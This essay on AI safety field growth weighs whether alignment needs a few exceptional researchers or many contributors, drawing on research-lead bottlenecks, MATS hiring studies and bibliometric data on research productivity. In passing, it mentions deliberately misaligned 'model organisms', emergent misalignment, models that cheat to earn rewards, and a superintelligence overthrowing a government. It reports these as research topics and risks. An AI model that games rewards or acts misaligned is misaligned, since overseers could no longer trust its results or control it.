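Aschenbrenner wanted "the best ML researchers in the world" and complained that OpenAI's seven alignment researchers were not its most legendary ones. His model was Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines. But a field can be selective without being small when the pool is this large. The best 1% of 100,000 researchers would be 1,000 people, more than three times as many as worked on alignment at the time.

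Yudkowsky would object that brilliant people from fields with quick feedback may do badly in a field without any. Aschenbrenner's answer assumes that alignment has become a field with feedback, so the skills of machine-learning researchers should transfer. He didn't think all empirical work deserved more people, though. He thought much of it was only vaguely related to the problem, or used techniques that would predictably fail on superhuman systems. He was glad that companies planned to improve their methods step by step and get AI to help, but he called it embarrassing that nobody had a better plan.

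### Whether the lessons carry over

If Aschenbrenner was right about those techniques, a thousand people could divide the work perfectly and still make no progress on the main problem. Wentworth's charge that researchers choose easy problems is one version of this objection. *PSA* makes a milder one. Nguyen and peterbarnett wrote it after meeting someone who assumed that a large share of the safety community was working directly on how to align superintelligence. After readers objected, they called their original title unnecessarily provocative and stressed that much of the other work aims at the same goal indirectly. They also acknowledged that making current models behave well might help with more ambitious alignment.

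The commenter who counted a few hundred direct researchers thought this still conceded too little, and that it would be a "huge mistake" to conclude that incremental work doesn't help. They expected many of its methods and lessons to stay important as AI improves. One of the best ways to work on alignment might be to develop "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them, such as those Wang and colleagues trained on bad advice.

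This commenter also valued theory, and considered ARC's work some of the most promising on the difficulties of aligning much stronger systems. They saw a real chance that incremental methods would break down once AI began to improve very fast, or would never work particularly well.

The case for empirical work depends on future AI resembling present AI closely enough for the lessons to carry over. Christiano argued for taking this possibility seriously in an early essay from 2016, which *"Prosaic AI alignment": 10 years later* (Morgan S, 2026) describes as a founding text of empirical safety research. He wrote that people might build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that in that case researchers could start on the alignment problem straight away. A commenter on *PSA* thought events had borne this out, since companies had produced very capable models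 through trial and error, with only a narrow understanding of how they worked. The commenter thought alignment would probably develop in the same way. Another pointed out that incremental work becomes more attractive as AI improves, because the faults of real models get closer to the ones people originally worried about.

Several commenters pointed out that people preserved food in cans about fifty years before germ theory explained why it worked, and built steam engines about a century before thermodynamics. Others countered with general relativity, which Einstein worked out largely from theoretical principles. The more important reply was that early engineers' mistakes did limited damage. An explosion at Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence might kill everyone. Theory helps most when people have to get something right the first time, because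 without it they may miss a necessary step, such as boiling the can to keep food from spoiling.

Someone presenting the supporters' case for incremental work compared it to the development of computer chips. If engineers had started by trying to make today's chips, so many things would have gone wrong at once that they could have learned little from each failure. Instead, they solved the problems of each generation before moving on to the next. The comparison seems to fit AI as long as each generation differs only moderately from the last and people survive its failures. Yudkowsky expects at least one step where people don't survive the failures.

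*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) reports that more capable models have also become more aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. Defenders of empirical safety work expected progress on current models, but this progress doesn't settle the dispute. Most of their critics can accept it too, since they expect the methods to fail only on systems that people can no longer supervise.

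Good results on current models could weaken the case for hiring. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left a safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough. If he is right, the field may need people to apply those strategies, but it would have less need for a thousand new researchers. The article, however, argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

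Many defenders also answer that present methods only have to make the next generation or two of AI trustworthy enough to help with the remaining research, and don't have to work on superintelligence. Christiano described a version of this argument in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026). He expects better graders, and fixes for models that cheat to earn rewards, to help for the next few generations. He doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find the solution. Several approaches together might have better odds, unless they all fail for the same reason.

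In the same interview, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, there will be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government. On that schedule, a theory that takes thirty years of serial work would come far too late, which favours work that many people can do at once. The schedule also favours people who can already do that work, because the few months Jones allowed for learning machine learning would use up much of the time.

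Critics answer that people would have to judge whether the AI's alignment research was any good, and that this gets harder as they hand over more of it. Some also think the empirical work does harm. As Halberstadt summarises their argument, companies can't release a model until it behaves acceptably, so researchers who make it behave speed the companies up without making superintelligence any safer. The researchers may also prevent a warning shot, a failure alarming enough to make people pause AI research. Anyone who accepts this argument should want fewer people in such jobs, even if the work can be divided among many people.

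### Who does the work on recent papers

Some recent papers state what each author did, which roughly shows how widely researchers divide the work. The emergent misalignment study, which involved dozens of separate training runs, lists six of its nine authors as core contributors.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on building alignment into a model from the start of its training, credits fifteen people. Three of the fifteen led the project together, ran the vast majority of the experiments and led the writing. Three senior supervisors shaped the vision, and one of them gave close advice throughout. Of the other nine, who had smaller roles, three helped with early versions of the evaluations, four contributed in the project's first stages, and two helped with editing and conceptual guidance.

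*The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of how language models represent harm to themselves and whether they act on it, depended mainly on two people. The lead author set the direction, designed and implemented the original experiments, and wrote most of the paper. For the second version, another researcher designed and ran a long series of follow-up tests. Some checked whether changing the model's internal activity in a random direction, or one associated with sadness, would have the same effect. Someone outside the team then shared an analysis that led to a check with 100 more random directions. AI models helped with most of the coding.

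The second researcher's contribution is close to what defenders of a larger field have in mind. The question already existed, and another capable person made the answer more reliable by testing it harder. The work still took skill, since that researcher designed the tests as well as running them.

Some teams are larger. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), on developing a model's safety and intelligence together, lists a scientific director in charge of strategy, an overall technical lead, and, below them, people responsible for major parts of the project, leaders of smaller teams, and two ranks of contributors. It also thanks four project managers for their coordination. Empirical work can evidently use many people at different levels of responsibility, but a team this large needs people to manage it.

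Four papers are not a representative sample, and teams may be small because money is short. Author lists also leave people out. The experiments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, for example, used a Swiss national supercomputer that somebody had to build and maintain. Jones's engineers may often do this kind of work, which a field depends on even when no paper credits the people who do it.

Limited access to models also restricts the division of labour. Wang and colleagues could look inside GPT-4o because they worked at OpenAI, which doesn't let others inspect the model. A commenter on *PSA* thought outsiders were losing influence as the main companies grew and shared less, since few outsiders can work with the largest models and fewer can train them. A thousand new researchers outside the companies would mostly have to use smaller or openly available models.

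In 2022, the advocates of growth proposed hundreds of small groups. The contribution statements fit that proposal better than they fit the idea of many people working on one experiment. A thousand newcomers in teams of five would make 200 teams, and each team would need somebody who could decide what to work on.

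## The view that research leads set the limit

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, a fellowship programme in Berkeley and London, thinks the field is short of people who can direct such teams. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, a short memo written for discussion, Kidd (2023) argued that the field should pursue many more lines of research at once, but that the number of research leads limits how many it can pursue.

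### Why leads are scarcer than contributors

Kidd wanted more lines of research for several reasons. If powerful AI arrives soon, the existing teams may not have enough time to finish work that must be done in sequence. Nobody knows which approach will work, so he wanted a portfolio of approaches that would fail for different reasons. He also wanted each organisation to stay small, because he thought one that outgrew its research managers would lose its focus. Growth therefore has to come largely from new teams, each of which needs a lead.

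He described a good lead as someone who "owns" a threat model (an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe) and a theory of change (an account of how the research would help prevent it). Alignment researchers have little ground truth to check their work against, and much of the work that is ready to start could also make AI more capable, so someone has to weigh the benefit against the harm. If new kinds of AI change the threats, the lead also has to change the agenda.

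Kidd thought contributors were much easier to find than research leads. Machine-learning bootcamps can train them without taking up alignment researchers' time, since tutors who know machine learning are abundant. Contributors also don't have to share the field's aims as closely as leads do, so the pool is larger.

He called contributors "a serial bottleneck" and leads "a parallel bottleneck". He doesn't explain this further in the memo, but a reading that fits the rest of his argument is that a shortage of contributors slows each project, while a shortage of leads reduces the number of projects running at the same time. Suppose a lead has a project that would take a full team two years. With too few contributors, it might take five. Without the lead, nobody starts it, and the contributors join projects that already have people.

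People who doubt stacking had complained that newcomers with vision start in new directions. For Kidd that is an advantage.

His evidence was a handful of cases. Redwood Research, a non-profit that does mostly empirical work, had shrunk partly because it couldn't hire or train more research managers. When one promising researcher joined MIRI, the institute immediately hired five people, despite a long hiring freeze. Few new alignment organisations had appeared, even though interest in the subject was great. A lack of money could also explain some of this.

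Kidd's proposed remedy was mentorship alongside a group of other new researchers. A mentor gives quick feedback, steers people away from predictable mistakes and passes on unwritten knowledge. Kidd wanted newcomers to "download, but don't defer", learning a mentor's way of thinking well enough to criticise it, and he pointed to MATS fellows who had done this. Yudkowsky, who never found his own replacement, would expect less from such training. Kidd's own organisation also provides the mentorship he recommends.

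### What employers wanted

MATS later investigated the claim that a lack of research leadership holds the field back. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. The interviews were anonymous and lasted between half an hour and two hours.

The study sorts researchers into three types. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano, link theory to experiments and choose what to work on from their own high-level ideas. Iterators are strong experimenters who get results quickly and use them to decide what to try next. Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but are best at managing people and projects. Demand for each type depended on the kind of organisation.

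| Where the researchers would work | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Most small organisations exist to pursue one founder's idea, so they have little use for a second Connector. They begin to need managers as they approach about twenty staff. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals within a few established directions to proposals in many new ones, nearly the opposite of what Kidd had asked for.

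yams and colleagues concluded that the claim about research leadership was "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It applied mainly to mid-sized organisations, and even there people skills often mattered more than deep insight. Kidd managed and edited this study, so it counts in its favour that it qualified his own claim.

Employers in 2024 mostly wanted help supervising people rather than setting a direction. Some who were looking for a manager with strong research vision had noticed that such people tended to be worse at compromise. They prioritized people skills because their existing leaders could supply the vision. One of the study's researchers reported that many interviewees wanted something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors to set directions. That is one Amplifier for every five Iterators, but only one Connector for every 25 to 50.

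If this is the real shortage, it should be easier to fix than the one Kidd described, since other industries train many managers. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), careers advice based partly on a conversation with Kidd, calls research management a substantial bottleneck and says people often needn't be great researchers to do it well. The jobs stay unfilled partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do the research themselves. A critic of MATS has argued instead that the programme's biggest problem is having almost no great researchers on its staff, which makes it harder to steer. Both could be right, because a manager can get a project finished without being able to judge whether it was worth doing.

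One reader of the 2024 study said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. None of the 67 organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* would advertise for someone to found a new one. The study's authors replied that they had deliberately said little about founding organisations. Their finding that few employers want Connectors is therefore weak evidence about how many new agendas the field needs.

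MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025 for *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and his findings were closer to Kidd's original claim. Even organisations with money lacked senior people who could supervise, and each supervisor could mentor only a few juniors before the quality suffered. Employers had therefore become extremely selective. They wanted people who could work alone and set their own agenda from the start, and they relied heavily on trusted colleagues' recommendations to find them. Junior researchers can easily get stuck, because they need supervision to become independent but cannot get hired until they are. Some larger organisations, by contrast, had supervisors to spare but no permission to add staff.

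Technical employers still preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine experiments. The study suggests that the field may already gain more from people who set agendas than from people who work on existing ones.

Both studies rest on impressions. MATS chose the interviewees, in the second study according to its own understanding of the field, and neither study reports how many of them held each view. MATS also provides mentorship, so a finding that mentors are valuable is in its interest. When a reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, Teichman answered that nobody had specifically assessed it, though he thought the three types still made sense. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) uses evidence that is easier to count, three years of advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job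 board, but advertisements also leave out organisations that don't exist yet.

Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people entering the field, said in April 2026 that the tightest constraint was a shortage of generalists, such as programme managers, founders and chiefs of staff. In their experience, an advertisement for a researcher often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a non-research job often attracted at most five among hundreds of applicants. They were announcing a training programme for generalists, so they too had an interest in the answer. But their list of generalists includes people who manage researchers and people who found research organisations, so they disagree with Kidd less than it first appears.

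### How fast a field can grow

An example with invented numbers shows how supervision could limit growth. Suppose each lead can supervise four contributors, one contributor in twenty becomes a lead each year, and nobody leaves. A field with 100 leads has room for 400 contributors. After a year, 20 of the contributors have become leads, so there are 120 leads with room for 480 contributors. Since 380 of the original contributors remain, 100 newcomers can join. If 1,000 people want to join, 900 will have no supervisor.

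The field has grown by 20%, and it will grow by 20% every year for as long as the numbers hold. In general, if each lead supervises s people and a fraction p of them become leads each year, the yearly growth rate is

s × p

Growing at 20% a year, the field doubles in just under four years. If one contributor in ten becomes a lead, the growth rate rises to 40% and the field doubles in about two years. After five years it has about 2,700 people instead of 1,240.

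Giving each lead eight contributors instead of four would also raise the growth rate to 40% and immediately create 400 extra places. But Kidd argues that contributors become leads through good supervision. If halving the supervision each contributor gets also halves the fraction who become leads, growth falls back to 20% and the 400 places are a one-off gain.

Keeping leads matters as much as training new ones. If one lead in ten leaves each year, growth drops from 20% to 10%. Doubling the fraction of contributors who become leads would then triple growth to 30%. Leads can also come from outside. Ten experienced physicists or machine-learning researchers who could lead from the first day would make room for another forty people.

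The AI safety field grew by about 21% a year, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. This matches the rate in the example, but it isn't evidence that research leads set the limit, because a shortage of money could hold a field to the same rate.

### Applicants, places and mentors

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) wrote that mentor applications to MATS were growing by 50% a year and fellow applications even faster, while the number of working researchers was growing by only 25%. He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. At 25% a year, it would become about six times larger. Kidd called the post "a lot of hot takes" and acknowledged his conflict of interest.

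Interest has risen sharply since then. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) records 2,210 completed applications for the summer 2026 cohort, up from 1,296 for the previous one. Kairos (2026) received 6,000 applications for a round of SPAR, its part-time remote research programme, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 people. Many of the additional applications were weak, but the number of strong ones also grew, though more slowly. Kairos and Constellation estimated that research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. That is three or four times the 604 full-time equivalents in technical research a year earlier, although some fellows work part-time or on policy.

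It is harder to say how many good applicants a lack of supervision keeps out. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives a partial answer for the summer 2026 cohort. Of 2,203 applicants, 804 got as far as applying to particular mentors or research groups, which ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. Those 63 are the clearest cases of people who might have been supervised if there had been more places. The true number could be higher, because a mentor with one or two places has little reason to rank everyone who would be good enough. Even so, the figures aren't evidence that most of the roughly 2,000 unsuccessful applicants lacked only a supervisor.

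At MATS, the number of mentors has grown faster than the number of fellows. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors, *Summer 2025* lists 98 and 57, and *Summer 2026* lists 120 and 100. Kidd reported in a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders* that MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026.

So there is no simple shortage of willing supervisors. Good leads may be rare among the volunteers, or MATS may lack the money and space for more fellows. The ratio of fellows to mentors is also a poor measure of how many people a lead could direct, because several mentors may share a project and most have other jobs. MATS promises fellows at least an hour a week with a mentor. Its research managers, who meet most fellows every week, help with planning and with obstacles to the research.

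SPAR sets a lower bar for its mentors, typically looking for research experience like that of a late-stage doctoral student or a former MATS fellow. It asks them for two to ten hours a week. A fellow can therefore become a mentor the next year, and Kairos is hiring research managers to support less experienced mentors. In the example, a much larger fraction of contributors would become leads. But many of these mentors might not meet Kidd's standard of owning a threat model. Some employers also told MATS that three months is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

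### Why both camps can claim the finding

Those who think alignment needs a few exceptional people can point out that, if Kidd is right, a scarce kind of person determines how much everyone else achieves. Kidd thinks such people are scarce mainly because researchers have little to tell them whether they are on the right track, which is close to Yudkowsky's reason. In the example, one additional lead means five more people in the field immediately and about 31 more after ten years.

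Advocates of a larger field can use the same arithmetic. Four of those first five people are contributors, and if their work were worthless, a lead would achieve no more with them than alone. Contributors also become leads. In the example, a thousand contributors would produce 50 new leads a year, though they would need 250 existing leads to supervise them.

The two camps would put different numbers into the example. Yudkowsky's experience suggests that almost no contributors become leads, in which case the field stays at 500 people however many apply. Jones's great engineers might need little supervision, so one lead could direct many more than four. Kidd's position requires leads to be scarce but trainable, and nobody has measured how often contributors become leads.

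The example also assumes that every lead chooses a direction worth following. Like Wentworth, a critic of *AI safety undervalues founders* thought that newcomers tend to drift onto easier problems, and that people therefore overestimate the benefit of recruiting and training them. The critic said MATS had drifted the same way, dropping nearly all of its mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, that both did important research, and that a committee including experts in their field had informed the difficult decision to drop them. The critic agreed that these were the two mentors and called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had encountered, but still thought Kidd was responsible for choosing research directions better than the field does.

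## How concentrated research output is

Yudkowsky, Wentworth and Kidd all describe a scarce kind of researcher, but none of them estimates how much more such a person produces than an ordinary colleague. In science generally, people have been counting papers and citations since the 1920s. These counts are poor measures of progress on alignment, but they give a fair idea of how much researchers usually differ in output. They also contradict the often-quoted rule that half of a field's work comes from the square root of the number of its members.

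### Lotka's chemists and physicists

Lotka (1926), in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, wanted to know how much "men of different calibre" contribute to science. He counted the entries for every author whose name began with A or B in the 1907 to 1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, which listed practically all new work in chemistry. He left out companies and credited joint work to the senior author. The 6,891 authors he counted had 22,934 works between them. Of them, 3,991 (57.9%) had a single work, while the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden had 346.

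The average chemist published 3.3 works, so Abderhalden published as much as 104 average chemists. Lotka suspected that nobody reached totals this high without help, because senior authors got the credit for works they wrote with others.

He also counted names in Felix Auerbach's tables of the history of physics up to 1900, a small book that included only outstanding contributions. It listed 1,325 physicists and 3,398 contributions. Of the physicists, 59.2% appeared once, and the two most productive appeared 48 times each.

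Both lists roughly followed the pattern now known as Lotka's law, or the inverse-square law, in which the fraction of authors with exactly n works is

(6/π²) × 1/n²

The constant is 6/π², or about 0.61, because the fractions of authors must add up to one and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6. Under the law, 61% of authors have one work, 15% have two and 7% have three.

Lotka found the exponent by plotting the number of authors against the number of works on logarithmic axes. A power law makes a straight line on such a graph, whose slope gives the exponent. He got 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists, and rounded both to 2.

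Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, criticise Lotka's data and method. He fitted his line only to chemists with up to 30 works and physicists with up to 17, because so few people had more that the numbers fluctuated. This left out the most productive authors, whose works made up 16.65% of the chemistry total and 13.27% of the physics total. Statisticians also now consider the straight-line method unreliable, since many other curves look nearly straight over a short stretch of a logarithmic graph.

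Lotka's law fails in the part of the data that he cut off. His full table has 71 chemists with more than 30 works, but the inverse-square law predicts about 137, and the exponent he actually fitted predicts about 210. The table has 413 chemists with 10 to 30 works, more than the predicted 300 or so. Lotka wrote in a footnote that there were somewhat more very productive people than the law would lead one to expect, which is true in that range but not above 30 works.

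The table is more useful than the law. Summing its rows shows that the top 1% of chemists wrote about 16% of the works and the top 10% about 53%. Among Auerbach's physicists, the top 1% made about 12% of the contributions and the top 10% about 44%. The physics list was slightly less concentrated than the chemistry list, even though it included only outstanding contributions and the chemistry list included everything.

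### Price's square-root law

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that half the papers in a scientific field come from a group of authors whose size is the square root of the total number of authors. By this rule, ten people would write half the papers in a field of 100, and a hundred people would write half the papers in a field of 10,000.

Lotka's data don't fit the rule that the square root of the number of authors produces half the work. Of 6,891 chemists, the 83 most productive (the square root) wrote about 18% of the works, and it took about 600, or 9%, to write half. Among the physicists, the top 36 (again the square root) made about 22% of the contributions, and it took about 180 to make half.

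Price's law greatly overstates how skewed output is in both of Lotka's lists, although people often say the law fails because it understates the skew. In *Price distribution*, Glänzel and Schubert (1985) worked out the exact distribution that would satisfy the law and found no empirical support for using it as a model of how much people publish.

The law does have some mathematics behind it. Mingers and Leydesdorff (2015), in *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics*, say that it can be derived from Lotka's law. A later model by de Solla Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), makes the connection clearer. The model gives each person an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Drawing red counts as a success, and the person puts the ball back with another red one, which makes the next success more likely. Drawing black ends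 the game. Half the people fail on the first draw, but two-thirds of the rest succeed on the second, and three-quarters of those succeed on the third.

If N people play, the leader ends up with about N successes, the runner-up with about N/2, and the person in place m with about N/m. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k is roughly ln k + 0.58, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the top k people have a share of about

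(ln k + 0.58) / (ln N + 0.58)

The logarithm of √N is half the logarithm of N, so setting k to √N gives a share slightly over one half, which is Price's law.

The model would require the most productive of 6,891 chemists to publish about 6,900 works in ten years, or nearly two a day. Abderhalden published one every ten or eleven days. Since the leader's output has to grow with the number of people in the field, the model gets less realistic as the field grows.

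### What happens when a field grows

Price's law also implies that bigger fields are more concentrated. If √N of a field's N people write half the papers, they make up 1/√N of the field, which is 10% of a field of 100, 1% of a field of 10,000, and 0.1% of a field of a million.

*Price's law is not intensive* (2021), a short blog post by a critic of the law, explains why this is odd. Suppose ten separate research communities have 100 people each, and ten people in each community write half its papers. If we count them as a single community of 1,000, 100 people still write half the papers, but under Price's law the number should be 32. The law can't hold both for the ten communities and for their total, so whether it holds depends on where somebody draws the boundary of a field.

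In *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades*, Kwiek and Roszka (2024) followed 152,043 Polish scientists in 15 disciplines, who published 587,558 articles and conference papers between 1992 and 2021. They divided this span into five periods and ranked the scientists within each discipline and period. The number of scientists publishing rose from 23,166 in the first period to 93,092 in the last. Under Price's law, that growth should have halved the fraction of scientists who produce half the output, from 0.66% to 0.33%.

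Concentration barely changed. The top 10% produced 43.8% of the output in the first period and 45.5% in the last, and the top 1% produced 10.1% and then 10.8%. The pattern was much the same within individual disciplines. In medicine, the largest, Price's law predicts that 182 people would produce half of the output in the last period, but the top 1%, about 330 people, produced 11.9%.

Under Price's law, if the 604 people in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* became 10,000, the number who produce half the work would rise from 25 to only 100. This could be used to argue against expanding AI safety, but even in Price's own model the newcomers wouldn't be useless. Average output per person rises with the logarithm of the number of people, so doubling the field's size more than doubles its total output. The core's share of the people shrinks because each of its members produces more and more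 as the field grows, which no real scientist could keep doing.

### Papers and citations today

Kwiek and Roszka conclude from their figures that 10% of scientists produce about half of the output, which they call the "10/50 rule". They weighted each article by its journal's citation percentile, so an article in a journal at the 90th percentile counted as 0.9, and one in a journal at the 10th percentile or below counted as 0.1. They gave every coauthor full credit and left out papers with more than 100 authors. They also repeated the analysis without the weights, and with credit divided among coauthors, and report very similar patterns.

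The rule is an average, and concentration varies by discipline. In the last period the top 10% produced 58.1% of the output in pharmacology but 39.3% in mathematics and 39.2% in neuroscience. Computer science, the closest of the 15 disciplines to most AI safety work, was near the average, at 45.0% for the top 10% and 12.0% for the top 1%. Concentration also varies by country. Kwiek and Roszka mention an older study of Norway, where the top 20% produced about half of the output, and one of Italy, where 12% of scientists produced 35%.

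Some of the concentration also comes from comparing people at different stages of their careers. The Polish data include doctoral students who had published at least once, and 58% of the people in the last period had been publishing for less than ten years. A student with one article might have published as much as a professor with thirty had at the same age.

A newer study by the same researchers, *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026), gives prestigious journals much more weight. It covers 144,314 Polish scientists and 433,546 journal articles from the same thirty years, and weights each article by its journal's percentile raised to the power of 2.5. An article in a journal at the 90th percentile then counts more than four times as much as one in a journal at the 50th, compared with less than twice as much under the earlier weighting. On this measure, the top 10% of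 scientists usually produced between a third and somewhat more than half of the output, depending on the discipline. The scientists outside the top 10% still wrote most of the articles.

The study's main finding is that the top 10% of scientists differ from the rest chiefly in how often they publish in the best journals. In computer science, 46% of their articles in the last period studied were in the top tenth of journals, compared with 28% for other scientists. This is partly circular, since the score used to select the top 10% rewards articles in those journals.

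Dividing credit among coauthors matters most where teams are very large. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013) examines the *Physical Review*, a leading family of physics journals. Of the fifty authors with the most papers, only one stayed on the list after the researchers removed papers with fifty or more authors. When they split the credit for each paper equally among its authors, the large collaborations affected the results much less, but output was still highly skewed.

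Citations are more concentrated than papers. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2026) analyzes Google Scholar records for eight universities. On average, the most-cited 10% of a university's scientists had 61% of its citations, the top 1% had 20%, and the bottom half had 5%. At Princeton, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had 666,949 citations, about half as many as the bottom half of the university's list combined.

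These figures depend on how Frahm and Shepelyansky counted. They included only scientists with at least 500 citations, to keep out students and people early in their careers, which left 2,454 of Princeton's 5,973. They then subtracted 500 from each person's total, so somebody with 600 citations counted as having 100. They also combined all subjects and periods, so Princeton's list includes Albert Einstein, in ninth place, and its mathematicians are compared with people in fields where citations are far more common. The Polish rankings avoid this problem by comparing scientists only with others in the same discipline and period.

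A table in the same study shows how citations are divided among each of 25 well-known scientists' own papers, not how scientists differ from one another. For the 15 Nobel laureates in it, the top 10% of papers received 71% of the citations on average, and the top 1%, or about five papers each, received 31%. Three papers account for about half of the citations of Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks. Most of even these scientists' papers had little influence by this measure, so a high citation total may depend on a handful of papers.

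### Whether output follows a power law

Psychologists have had a similar argument about work in general. O'Boyle and Aguinis claimed in 2012 that individual performance follows a power law instead of a bell curve, among entertainers, politicians and athletes as well as researchers. If they are right, the few people at the top matter enormously. Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in 2014 that the shape of the distribution depends heavily on how performance is measured. A count of Nobel Prizes, for example, gives almost everybody zero, even if their abilities are similar. A supervisor's rating from one to five can't show that somebody is a hundred times better than a colleague.

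One way to check whether research output follows a power law is to compare the shares produced by smaller and smaller top groups. If a power law covers everybody, the same split repeats within each group. For example, if the top 10% produce half of the total, the top tenth of those people produce half of that half, so the top 1% produce 25% and the top 0.1% produce 12.5%. A lognormal with the same share for the top 10% gives these smaller groups less. The table compares both curves with the four datasets, with each curve fitted to match the share of the top 10%.

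| What was counted | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 1% in a lognormal | Top 1% in a power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works by chemists, 1907–1916 | 53% | 16% | 16% | 28% |
| Outstanding contributions by physicists, up to 1900 | 44% | 12% | 11% | 19% |
| Weighted output of Polish scientists, 2016–2021 | 46% | 11% | 12% | 21% |
| Citations at eight universities, 2026 | 61% | 20% | 22% | 37% |

The lognormal's predictions are within about two percentage points every time, while the power law greatly overestimates the top 1%'s share. In Kwiek and Roszka's data, the top tenth of the most productive 10% of scientists produced about 24% of that group's output. They would have produced 46% if the group behaved like a small copy of the whole distribution, as a power law requires. This result doesn't support Kwiek and Roszka's description of the most productive scientists as behaving like such a copy.

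Delabays and Tyloo (2022), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of the Number of Papers within Scientific Journals*, tested this more carefully by counting how many papers each author had published in each of 14 journals, including *Nature*, *The Lancet* and the *Annals of Mathematics*. For each journal, they found the best-fitting power law and used it to generate 5,000 artificial datasets. They rejected the power law if fewer than 5% of these datasets fit it worse than the real data did. They rejected it for all 14 journals, most of which had fewer extremely prolific authors than the power law implied.

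A power law with a cutoff, which falls faster at high numbers, passed the test for three journals, and another heavy-tailed curve passed for two. None of the curves tested fitted the other nine. The researchers suggest that prolific authors find it easier to publish again, as in Price's urns, but that careers end.

They also tried the lognormal and rejected it because it was far from matching the data. But they counted papers in a single journal, where most authors appear only once or twice, and a smooth curve is bound to fit such small whole numbers badly. With tens of thousands of authors, a test like theirs can also reject a curve for errors too small to matter to a funder. The lognormal is still only an approximation. The table supports using it as far as the top 1%, but doesn't show how well it describes the top one in ten thousand.

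### Ten people or a thousand

The 10/50 rule gives a value for σ, the spread of the lognormal. The top 10% of people are those above z = 1.28 on the bell curve, and their share of output is Φ(σ − 1.28), which equals one half when σ is 1.28. With that σ, the top 1% produce Φ(1.28 − 2.33), or about 15%, of output, and somebody at the 99th percentile produces about 20 times as much as the median person. The top 1% in Poland actually produced 11%, so a σ of 1.28 is a little high for the data behind the rule.

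The funder with 100,000 candidates can support either the ten who will turn out best or a thousand picked at random. The thousand produce 1,000 units. If σ is 1.28, the ten produce about 740. The two groups produce the same amount when σ is about 1.39.

Estimates from real research fall on both sides of that line. The top 10% in the latest Polish period imply a σ of 1.17, at which the ten people produce about 540 units. Lotka's chemists imply 1.35 and about 890 units, and citations at the eight universities imply 1.56 and about 1,600 units. A funder would therefore prefer the ten if it judged output by citations, and the thousand if it counted papers. These figures assume that the funder can pick the right ten. If its ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with later results, the 1,600 units fall to about 170.

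The ten are the top 0.01% of the candidates, so these figures also assume that the lognormal holds far beyond the top 1%, where nobody has checked it. The dispute about power laws matters here because the ten would produce 6,250 units under a power law that obeyed the 10/50 rule. In Lotka's data, Abderhalden came first out of nearly 7,000 people and published 104 times the average, which is somewhat more than the lognormal predicts for first place. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only one person and he had help.

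The concentration of output varies much more widely across other kinds of work. In 2021, Daniel and Todd reviewed studies of performance in many fields and found that the top 1% produced from about 4% to over 80% of the total. If output in each field were lognormally distributed, σ would range from about 0.6 to 3.2, and the funder's ten people would produce from about 80 to about 29,000 units. Scientific papers are towards the lower end of this range. Someone who cites heavy tails in general to argue for a few exceptional researchers could be relying on examples from the upper end.

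### From science in general to AI safety

Papers per author in AI research as a whole give a rough comparison for AI safety. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) fits Lotka's formula to the worldwide AI literature and gets an exponent of 2.84. A higher exponent means fewer prolific authors. At 2.84, about 81% of authors would have a single paper, compared with 61% under the inverse-square law. The top 10% would write about a third of the papers and the top 1% about 12%. Both shares would be lower if the formula overstates the number of very prolific authors, as it did for Lotka's chemists.

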